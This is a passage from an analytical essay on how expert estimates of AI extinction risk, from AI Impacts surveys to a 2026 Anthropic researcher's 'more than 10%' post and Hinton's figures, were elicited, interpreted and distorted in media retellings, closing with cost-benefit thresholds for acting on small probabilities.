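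Researchers can test which format works better for risks with known answers, such as death by lightning or by a falling fridge. Pavel Atanasov, who works with Karger, was leading a large experiment to test this in 2024. The first few hundred participants were more accurate with some ways of asking than with others, though Karger warned that this result might not hold up. He hoped to move on to less certain questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, and gradually approach risks that have no base rate. The plan is sensible, but applying the results to an event that has never happened will still be an extrapolation.

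Asking AI researchers the extinction question in both formats would be a simpler test, and it could happen much sooner. If many of those who say "10%" also answered "1 in 10,000", their percentages would be much more like verbal phrases than rounded credences.

### Whether either answer is a belief

People who know their height give the same answer in feet and in centimetres, but the graduates' estimates were 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, so we can't be very confident that either figure is their credence. Percentages from the public also vary between surveys. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction caused by AI by 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%.

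The lower answer has one advantage: people gave it after seeing what very small probabilities look like. But it is too extreme to be a considered opinion for most people. Someone who gives only a 1% chance that the specialists' estimate of 3% is right, and otherwise rules out extinction by AI, should arrive at 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.03%. That is about 1 in 3,300, which is 9,000 times the graduates' median of 1 in 30 million. To hold to that median, a person must be nearly certain that the specialists are wrong, and few of the graduates can have had grounds for that.

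The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes changed very little between the two surveys. It was 40% when the graduates answered in percent and 50% when they answered as "1 in X". They seem to have had an opinion about how AI compares with other threats, and to have thought extinction unlikely, without any settled view of how unlikely.

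## "Half of AI researchers": how a survey answer was retold

In the spring of 2023, campaigners and journalists began saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which 81 people put the chance of an outcome broader than extinction at 10% or more.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisation contacted about 4,271 people and that 738 responded, each to a random selection of the questions. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt went through the anonymised data for Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and found that 149 people had answered the extinction question about "future AI advances", with a median of 5%, and 162 had answered the one about "human inability to control" AI, with a median of 10%. The 81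 people are half of those 162, 11% of the 738 who responded and 2% of the 4,271 contacted, and much of the later argument was about which of these percentages to use.

### From the survey to *Time*

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the advocacy organisation Center for Humane Technology, did most to make the figure famous. They used it in a talk to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In the transcript on The Singju Post, the speaker says that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI", and then repeats the claim. The organisation released the talk as a podcast on 24 March 2023, and the episode's page, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim first among the "major takeaways".

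On the same day, the two men and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the *New York Times*, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10% chance of crashing. Harris and Raskin also appeared on NBC's evening news. According to a transcript posted as *Video Link*, the presenter said that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction".

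A month later the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, replaced the plane with an asteroid. He asked *Time*'s readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave the asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He then wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least that chance, and linked to the survey.

| Version | Who gave at least 10% | To what |
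|---|---|---|
| Survey question about control | 81 of 162 respondents | Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from human inability to control AI |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems |
| Center for Humane Technology | Half of AI researchers | Extinction from inability to control AI |
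| NBC | Nearly half of the researchers in a survey | An extremely bad outcome like extinction |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers, and later in the article half of "all" of them | Extinction from AI |

Harari and colleagues described the outcome most fully but were the least accurate about who had answered. They wrote that the researchers were "behind the leading" AI companies. AI Impacts had actually chosen people who had published conference papers, and some were students. The figure of 700 was also wrong here, because 738 people took part in the survey but only 162 answered the question that had a median answer of 10%.

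The essay also attached that 10% to the wording of the other question. That question had 149 answers and a median of 5%, so at least 75 people said 5% or less, and at most 74 can have said 10% or more. "Half" was therefore too high for "future AI systems", though perhaps only slightly. In a post announcing the results, Grace (2022) wrote that the median was quite near the divide between 5% and 10%. NBC's "nearly half" fits a third question, about the long-run effects of AI, on which 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance.

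About half of respondents probably gave at least 10% whichever question they answered, so the choice of question made little difference to whether "half" was accurate. Heaping, the clustering of answers at round numbers, exaggerates the gap between the medians, which makes quoting only the question with the higher median look more like cherry-picking than it was.

Leaving out "disempowerment" was a more serious change, because nobody knows how much of their probability the 81 people who answered 10% or more assigned to everyone dying. *Time*'s readers had just read about an asteroid and would naturally assume that all of it was for everyone dying.

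Turning a median of 10% into "half gave at least 10%" is correct arithmetic. It is equally correct that the other half gave less than 10%, but only the first statement became a slogan. The slogan is also a poor guide to how worried the respondents were on average. The mean would be 5% if the 81 had all said exactly 10% and everyone else 0%, and almost 55% if the 81 had all said 100% and everyone else just under 10%. The actual mean was 20.5%.

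Finally, in most retellings, the researchers "believe" or "give" a 10% chance. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked people to "just give us your current best guesses". "Half of those who answered guessed 10% or more" would have been less impressive but helped the public judge how much confidence to place in the number.

### Later copies

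Other writers then repeated these secondhand versions. *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023), a column in the South African technology magazine Stuff, repeated the essay's figure and its aeroplane comparison. Futurism reprinted Tegmark's sentence. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quoted Harris's talk correctly, but its headline drops the 10%. This understates how worried the researchers were, because someone who gives extinction a 1% chance also believes that AI could cause it. AI Impacts found that only a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

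More careful writers made smaller mistakes. The website *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the 48% figure and the phrase "extremely bad" correctly, but it calls the respondents "738 attendees" of the conferences. They were authors, and 559 of them answered that question. A later academic survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reports that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave a catastrophic outcome *more* than a 10% chance. The published figure, 38% in the 2023 survey, was for *at least* 10%, and the difference could be considerable because answers cluster at round numbers such as 10%.

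### The four percent objection

Corrections appeared within weeks. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the website Warp News, Sundin (2023) objected that the question had a response rate of about 4% (162 of 4,271). He also considered the 22% rate among the 738 participants low.

This objection fails. A low response rate is worrying when the people who refuse to answer might differ from those who answer, but most of the 576 participants missing from Sundin's count never saw the question. AI Impacts picked at random who would see it, so the 162 who answered should resemble the rest of the 738 participants, apart from chance differences.

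The relevant response rate is therefore close to the survey's 17%. It may be somewhat lower, since about 27% of participants dropped out before the end, possibly for reasons connected with their opinions. Counting all of them as refusals gives 0.17 × 0.73, or about 12%, which is still low but three times Sundin's figure.

Random assignment does make the result less precise, because fewer people answer each question. If half of a large group would say 10% or more, the share in a random sample of 162 has a standard error of

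√(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 percentage points. The true share among people like the participants could easily lie anywhere between 42% and 58%. "About half" is a fair description of that range.

Weiss-Blatt considered it a stretch to present 81 people as half of all AI researchers, of whom there are hundreds of thousands, and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out the same number. The problem is that the respondents weren't a random sample of all AI researchers, not that the field is so large. A random sample of 162 would be almost as informative about 400,000 researchers as about 4,000. But AI Impacts wrote to authors from two conferences in a single year, and five in six of them did not take part.

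This objection is valid because, as with the 2023 survey, a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would change the result. If 40% of the non-respondents would have given at least 10%, the share for everyone contacted would be 0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 40%, or about 42%. The claim that half of *respondents* gave at least 10% requires no assumption about non-respondents.

Weiss-Blatt also argued that the survey was untrustworthy because AI Impacts had ties to organisations that worry about AI extinction, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sponsored it. Grace sent the 2022 invitations under various affiliations and logos, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. She reports in the AI Impacts FAQ that this made no systematic difference to how many people responded, though she says it wasn't a careful experiment. The comparison also can't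 show whether a MIRI logo attracted more worried people, because it covers only the number who responded. Still, it is weak evidence against the idea that researchers took the survey because they recognised the cause.

Weiss-Blatt asked the *New York Times* and *Time* to issue corrections. *Time*'s page for Tegmark's article, last modified in August 2026, still has the claim in both places.

Sundin also objected to the comparison with an aeroplane. Engineers who assess a plane have the plane itself, or at least a blueprint, while nobody yet knew how to build the AI that the survey asked about. He likened the question to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. He is right that the aeroplane comparison gives the researchers an engineer's authority. The asteroid comparison has the same fault, since astronomers can calculate an orbit. But the danger isn't necessarily smaller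 than the researchers guessed, and a passenger might reasonably refuse to board an aircraft that nobody understands.

### "A 5% chance"

When Grace and her colleagues posted the results of the next survey, conducted in 2023, in January 2024, the press mostly reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. "Half of AI researchers" had at least conveyed that the researchers disagreed, whereas the new wording sounds as if they had agreed on one figure, although a large minority of the respondents had answered with at least 10%.

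Journalists also mixed up the questions again. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* begins with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity, but the question about losing control had a median of 10%. Gizmodo put the lower number on the question with the higher median, the reverse of what Harari and colleagues had done the year before.

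Other retellings dropped the words "at least". Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" that AI could pose an existential threat. In the survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% *or more*, and some of them gave far more. Taken literally, Semafor's sentence also puts the 5% on AI being *able* to pose a threat, rather than on the bad outcome itself. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* opens by attributing the 5% chance to "over 1,500" researchers, a number that probably comes from the same 58%, or about 1,570 people.

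According to the video caption for The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. In the survey's abstract, which BroBible quoted, the 48% applies only to the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which works out to about a third of all respondents. Among all respondents, the share who saw a 5% chance was 58%, the figure Semafor used.

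Several of these mistakes in retelling the 2023 survey understated researchers' concern rather than exaggerating it. The Independent's figure is ten points too low, and Gizmodo's is half the median for the question it described. A reader who hears "5%" also wouldn't guess that the mean answer to the question about future AI advances was 16.2%.

A median is also easy to misreport. Someone repeating "researchers give extinction a 5% chance" from memory may say "5% of researchers expect extinction," which turns the group's middle estimate into the view of a fringe that the rest of the field could ignore.

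Other accounts did better in very few words. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, wrote under the headline that "they put the odds at around five percent", which makes clear that the odds are the researchers' opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the question in full and gives the median, the mean and the number of people who answered it, in two sentences that few newspapers would print.

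### The objection to asking at all

Some researchers blamed the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion.

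That is a good criticism of the long-run question, which includes the assumption. It doesn't apply to the extinction questions, which ask about AI advances without assuming how far they will go, and their medians were the same or higher. Dietterich's opinion of the subject also kept him out of the results, though one case can't show how common this was.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when the AI would exist. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation. She suspected that such surveys attract people who have less email to answer or who strongly want to be heard, which would mean the respondents were more junior.

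Dietterich doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. Grace doesn't claim that they were. In the FAQ she writes that people should treat the answers as rough estimates and that more dedicated study is needed. Her narrower defense of the survey is that even guesses are enough to disprove the common claim or assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to relax.

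For that purpose it hardly matters whether the median is 5% or 10%. In remarks that OODA Loop reproduces, Grace said what mattered was that most AI researchers do not consider the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "strongly implausible", and that this belief in "a non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. Émile Torres, a critic quoted alongside her, answered that such surveys have a poor record of predicting AI developments. Torres may be right, but that doesn't affect Grace's claim, which is about what researchers think, not whether they are correct.

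The headlines thus presented as a quantity what the person who ran the surveys treats more like a threshold.

### Why one figure spread and the rest did not

AI Impacts had given the press a fuller account in its 2022 summary. It reported the median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, then the 48% of respondents who were much more concerned and the 25% who gave 0%. The claim that a quarter of AI researchers see no chance of catastrophe would have been as faithful to the survey as the claim about half of them.

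Sundin showed how much depends on the choice. Of the 559 people who answered the long-run question, 110 gave an extremely *good* outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 50 gave an extremely bad outcome that high a chance. He joked that people who insisted on taking the survey seriously might as well announce that AI researchers see a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise. Only a fifth of respondents put the chance that high, but a headline has no room to mention this.

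Harris and Raskin also needed a single number for their aeroplane comparison. Passengers can imagine a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but they would struggle to imagine one whose engineers gave answers scattered from 0% to nearly 100%. The 10% figure is round, easy to repeat on a stage and far above any risk that people accept when they fly.

The full distribution would have supported their warning nearly as well. Suppose a quarter of the engineers say the plane cannot crash, about another quarter put the chance of a crash below 10%, and the rest put it at 10% or more. Most people would still refuse to board, as they would if the median estimate were 5% or 1%. The aeroplane analogy is meant to show that the risk is too high to accept, and any number that is clearly large enough would serve that purpose.

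If researchers meant the numbers as quantities, one would expect them to behave accordingly. According to a post discussed under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, they did not seem to. The post described the level of concern that machine-learning researchers showed in public as "wildly out of step" with half of them seeing a 10% chance that their work would end in catastrophe. A commenter replied that its author was reading too much into the survey by treating the answers as what the researchers believed all things considered. Either that or the marker reading would explain the mismatch. But public calm is weak evidence about private belief, because a researcher may sincerely think the danger is 10% and also think that quitting would not reduce it.

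## The "more than 10%" statement of September 2026

A survey of several hundred researchers put "10%" in the news in 2023, and in September 2026 a single researcher's reply to a colleague on the social network X did the same.

The colleague was Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, but he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express fear in private.

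Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call it fake. He also gave up money by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, and he argued that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

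Hubinger replied the same evening that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it act as people intend. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks each gave a different time frame, and only Hubinger gave a numerical probability.

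By the next day Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views. Hubinger's reply had 9.6 million at the time of the BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, so most people who knew the number probably heard it from a news story. More senior people had made much the same argument on at least four occasions since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), but the size of the audience and the political climate had changed.

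### What the post leaves open

In his first sentence, Hubinger says people at Anthropic believe that AI *could* kill everyone. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could agree. In the second, he gives the number as his personal opinion, but the word "it" is ambiguous. He may mean the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036, or the chance that an AI capable of killing them exists by then.

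The chance that an AI capable of killing everyone will exist can be much higher than the chance that it will kill everyone. Suppose there is a 40% chance that such an AI exists by 2036, and a 30% chance that it then kills everyone. The chance of extinction by that route is 12%, so "more than 10%" is true of both probabilities.

Hubinger was almost certainly giving the chance that the catastrophe would happen. People who discuss p(doom) normally do, and he went straight on to the lack of a plan for alignment, which bears on whether a powerful AI would kill people, not on whether it could. But journalists merged his two sentences into one and kept both "more than 10%" and "could". The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* is typical. The Financial Express even puts such a merged sentence in quotation marks, then quotes the sentence in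 which he gave the number, which has no "could".

A later paraphrase of Hinton in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* refers to an "uncomfortably high probability that the technology could pose an extinction risk", which combines three expressions of uncertainty. Taken literally, this is the probability of a possibility of a risk. Kent would have recognised the fault from "we believe it likely that", where he refused to multiply the two expressions. Most readers no doubt ignore the extra words, as Kent wanted them to, but someone who wants to play the warning down can truthfully say that it was only about what AI *could* do.

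"More than 10%" also gives a lower bound but no upper bound. The Spanish technology site Xataka objected that the figure might as well have been 90% or 0%, though Hubinger's wording does rule out 0%. In ordinary conversation, we would expect a person who believed 60% to say "more than half", so "more than 10%" suggests a figure not very far above ten. That inference is weaker when someone is making a case in public, because a lower bound is easier to defend than a best guess and may already be high enough to justify the action the speaker wants. Hubinger's credence could therefore be well above 10%.

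He later wrote that the risk from existing models was "low", but that he was worried AI might soon improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity. The BBC's report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) excerpts, mentions this near the top. A low risk from existing models is consistent with his 10% figure, because nearly all of the 10% could come from systems nobody has built yet. His figure therefore depends on how likely such systems are to arrive within ten years, and he gave no separate estimate of that.

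"Low" is a probability phrase with the usual defects, and Anthropic had used it too. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*, the company's August safety report said that the current risk from certain kinds of misalignment was low, as was the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research, though the company was less confident about the second than before. Anthropic therefore described these risks in words in its official report, and its employee gave a number in a post on X.

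### Hinton on *Newsnight*

On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire, presenter of the BBC programme *Newsnight*, asked Hinton about the post. According to NDTV Profit, she asked if he too saw a "greater than 10% chance" that AI could wipe out humanity in the next ten years. Hinton said that people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate." Derbyshire repeated this back to him, he said "Yes", and she replied, "Wow… oh my God."

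She had asked about a chance of more than 10%, but Hinton's answer was about a chance of 10%. He was also judging someone else's estimate, which is a weaker commitment than giving his own. A person who thinks nobody knows how to estimate the chance can hardly believe that 10% is the only reasonable answer, so Hinton might well have said the same of 5% or 20%.

Derbyshire may have understood that this wasn't a measurement and still been shocked that a Nobel laureate can't rule out a 10% chance of everyone dying. But the short clip that *Newsnight* posted begins with her restatement, so its viewers would hear him confirm the figure without hearing him say that nobody knows how to estimate it.

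### The retellings

News outlets changed much of the post when they reported it. Scribner reported in Axios that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity. Maxwell's (2026) headline on a local news site, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left out "more than" and "could". The bullet points above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the deadline as "this decade", which is earlier than the article's own "within the next decade". The Irish Times gave the deadline as 2030, and L'Express credited the figure to Coxon.

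| Version | Chance | Deadline | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Within the next decade | His own |
| Scribner | Non-zero | In the next decade | AI researchers |
| Maxwell (headline) | 10% | Within 10 years | An Anthropic researcher |
| Los Angeles Times (summary) | More than 10% | This decade | AI safety researchers at Anthropic |
| The Irish Times | More than 10% | By 2030 | A "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic |
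| L'Express | 10% | Within 10 years | Coxon |

"Non-zero" loses the most information. In the same article, Scribner lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who has put the chance at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. "Non-zero" fits both views, so it can't have been what made the statement newsworthy. People in AI circles often use it to mean "too large to ignore", but a newspaper reader may well take it to mean "practically zero".

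The change of deadline makes the claim considerably stronger. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk over ten years implies a risk of 1 − 0.9^0.43, or roughly 4.4%, by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the post. At a constant rate, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would also imply a ten-year risk of about 22%. Hubinger was worried about systems that don't exist yet, which suggests he would place less of the risk in the early years, unless he expects those systems very soon. The 2030 date probably came from Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which contained no number.

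The Irish Times also restated the figure as a chance of survival, telling readers that humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 are "almost 90 per cent". A risk of more than 10% means a chance of survival below 90%, and "almost" shows that the newspaper took Hubinger to mean only a little more than 10%.

A summary attached to Maxwell's article adds a different qualification, that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". This makes the estimate conditional, and the overall risk would be lower if there is a fair chance of having such safeguards. Hubinger's post contains no such condition. He thought Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem, and his figure presumably already allows for the possibility that it will.

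Several outlets confused the two researchers, and Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee. The mistake matters to anyone who judges a number by the speaker's motives. Coxon had left and forfeited his equity. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, where he ran the team that is supposed to prevent the outcome he was describing, and he posted a few weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios noted that some people took his post for a terrible blunder and others for marketing. An employee who blurts out the truth may be understating it, while one who is advertising is exaggerating.

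### Hinton's "wild guess"

Hinton had been giving figures of his own for more than a year, with different outcomes attached.

| When | Outcome | Chance | How he described the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, podcast interview | AI will "wipe us out" | 10–20% | "just gut" |
| December 2025, CNN | AI takes over the world | 10–20% | a "very real fear" |
| August 2026, CNN | p(doom), in Scribner's summary | 10–20% | a "wild guess" |
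| September 2026, BBC | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% | "not an unreasonable estimate" |

The first row comes from the transcript on The Singju Post and the second from Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a public discussion in which he gave a fifth version, a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, and said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

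Hinton made his bluntest remark in August on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), which billed the item on 12 August as a new warning from the "Godfather of A.I." Scribner quotes him as saying, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." That description also applies to his own estimate of 10% to 20%, which Scribner prints directly above the quotation. Four weeks later, on *Newsnight*, he accepted another such estimate.

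That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a guess can be a sincere credence. But his numbers have changed little, whatever happened, and that fits the quantity reading less well. In December 2025 he told CNN that he was probably more worried than before, because AI had progressed even faster than he had expected, yet he still said 10% to 20%. His estimate could have risen from 12% to 18% within that range, but a listener who heard only the numbers would conclude that nothing had changed.

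The numbers also vary just as little with the outcome. AI could take over without killing everyone, and could do either at any time in the future, so everyone dying within a decade should be much less likely than a takeover at some point. If Hinton gives 10% to everyone dying within a decade and 10% to 20% to a takeover, then at least half of the takeover risk comes from scenarios in which everyone is dead by 2036 (assuming that AI would have to take over to kill everyone). Someone could believe that, but he was more likely using the same numbers to express a general sense of danger.

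In October he told the *Guardian* that he was trying to convey "a really serious possibility of something happening". According to Common Dreams, he was answering critics who accused him of predicting that AI will wipe people out. He compared the risk to boarding a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would do, and added, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk."

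No other prominent speaker has endorsed the threshold reading as plainly as Hinton. He gave numbers to convey "a really serious possibility", whereas in 1951 Kent's chairman asked for numbers because he could not tell what "a serious possibility" meant. The members of Kent's Board had taken that phrase to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so the words would have alarmed some of them more than Hinton's figure.

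He said this while defending himself, and people under criticism tend to describe their earlier claims as modest. We also can't learn from it what Hubinger meant. Hubinger gave an outcome, a deadline and a number he called his own, as people do when they state a forecast, but "more than" and a round number would fit a threshold equally well.

### Musk's and Amodei's figures

In the days after the post, reporters listed other people's numbers to show that Hubinger wasn't alone. Besides Hinton, they most often cited Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

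Amodei's figure comes from 2025, when he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave an exact number for a vague outcome, with no deadline. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as a range, 10% to 25%, for a "catastrophic outcome". Someone who knows only the 25% figure will think Amodei more pessimistic than someone who knows the range will.

Musk's number is less clear. One Axios article says he has put the risk "as high as 20%", and Scribner, writing for Axios the same day, says "around 20%". Neither gives a date or says exactly what the risk is of. "As high as" makes 20% his upper limit, whereas "around" makes it his best guess. In the interview that Fortune reported, Hinton said he unfortunately agreed with Musk that there is a 10% to 20% chance AI will take over. If Hinton described Musk's view correctly, "as high as" is the more accurate wording.

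Some headlines reported Hubinger's "more than 10%" as "10%", and Musk's apparent upper limit of 20% became "around 20%". People can easily drop the limit when they repeat such a figure because the number makes sense without it.

Hubinger's claim was stronger than these estimates, which Axios presented as evidence that influential people had been echoing his position for years. Amodei's 25% covers anything that goes very badly at any time, and Hinton's 10% to 20% is often for a takeover. Hubinger gave *at least* 10% to the literal death of everyone within ten years, so he may be more pessimistic than Amodei even though Amodei's number is larger.

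Scribner's article also includes a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030. The highest estimate is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. Catastrophic harm does not necessarily mean human extinction, but a reader skimming the chart could easily mistake this figure for a p(doom) twice as high as Hubinger's, over a shorter period.

### What people did with the number

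View counts don't measure how many people believed the warning. Axios described an online panic, and a CNN story carried by Scripps News listed politicians, major news organisations and the singer Sheryl Crow among those alarmed. The story said the numbers "sounded precise" but the accounts of how everyone would die did not, and it quoted critics who object that nobody can test such a claim. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport treated the statement as a threat, which doesn't fit any of the three readings.

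A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. But Coxon had suggested that AI companies coordinate, and according to The Financial Express he raised the possibility of temporarily limiting further increases in capability if safety work could not keep up. The number spread more widely than these proposals, and without them "more than 10%" sounds like a forecast of something people can only wait for.

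Politicians said a lot about AI that week, but little of it depended on the figure. Senator Bernie Sanders had already written to the heads of AI companies in August asking them to pause. He then introduced a bill that, according to the Los Angeles Times, would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and Axios reported that he was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on the independent checking of AI systems, which legislators must have drafted long before Hubinger's post.

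The former British minister Darren Jones wrote an open letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to seek a multinational treaty on safe AI development. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, said the warnings shocked her but suggested that companies preparing to sell shares might be seeking publicity. The British government told CBS News that the risks "do not stop at national borders", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune (2026).

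None of these measures would obviously change if the chance were 3% or 30%. A treaty or a ban follows from the judgement that the danger is serious, and one would expect politicians to respond this way if they had heard a threshold claim. But they might equally have wanted the same measures without any number, as Sanders evidently did in August.

US President Donald Trump wrote later that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he maintained that the industry could regulate itself. Hinton compared self-regulation to letting tobacco companies design the warnings on their packets.

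By early November Hinton was warning of a smaller disaster that could come sooner. *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), 444's Hungarian report on his remarks to the *Guardian*, reports that he denied being a doomer because he doesn't think AI will necessarily wipe out humanity. He said an AI "Chernobyl", such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that stops the global payment system for a week, could come this year or next and might finally bring world leaders to their senses. He said only "could" and gave no probability, but the headline says he *expects* the first global act of AI sabotage within 14 months, the time from early November 2026 to the end of 2027.

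## Small probabilities as claims that a danger deserves action

Hinton told the *Guardian* that he gives numbers to convey that the risk from AI is serious. How high a probability must be to justify action depends on what is at stake and what can be done about the danger. For human extinction, a probability well below 10% can be enough.

Suppose *p* is the chance of a disaster if nobody takes a certain measure, *r* is the share of that risk the measure would remove, *L* is the loss in the disaster and *C* is the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

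*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) applies this rule to American counter-terrorism spending. It also rearranges the rule to find the break-even probability, *C* / (*r* × *L*), above which the measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

If a set of AI safety rules would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but have downsides as bad as losing 1 million lives, with 8 billion lives at stake, the rules would break even when the probability of extinction without them is 1 million / (0.1 × 8 billion), or 0.125%.

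| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Worth a cost of 1 million lives? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | No |
| 0.125% | 1 million | Breaks even |
| 1% | 8 million | Yes |
| 10% | 80 million | Yes |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support these rules, despite the tenfold difference. Someone who puts it at 0.01% should oppose them. If a researcher said "10%" to argue for the rules and the audience privately cut the figure to 2%, the lower figure would still support the rules.

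The *p* in this rule should be the chance of disaster without restrictions, but people can easily use the wrong one. A commenter under Hanania's article suspected that some optimistic forecasters give low numbers because they expect governments to ban or restrict AI. If so, their numbers are a poor argument against restrictions.

### Cheney's one percent

In November 2001, CIA officials briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the 11 September attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, quoted Cheney as replying that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were "a certainty".

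The CIA had some grounds for worry. London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* reports that a Libyan informant had told the agency that the scientists' organisation once approached Libya about building nuclear weapons. But Cheney was setting a threshold, above which the exact chance would no longer affect the response, rather than estimating that chance. He added that the matter was "not about our analysis". The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* says this made mere suspicion the standard for action.

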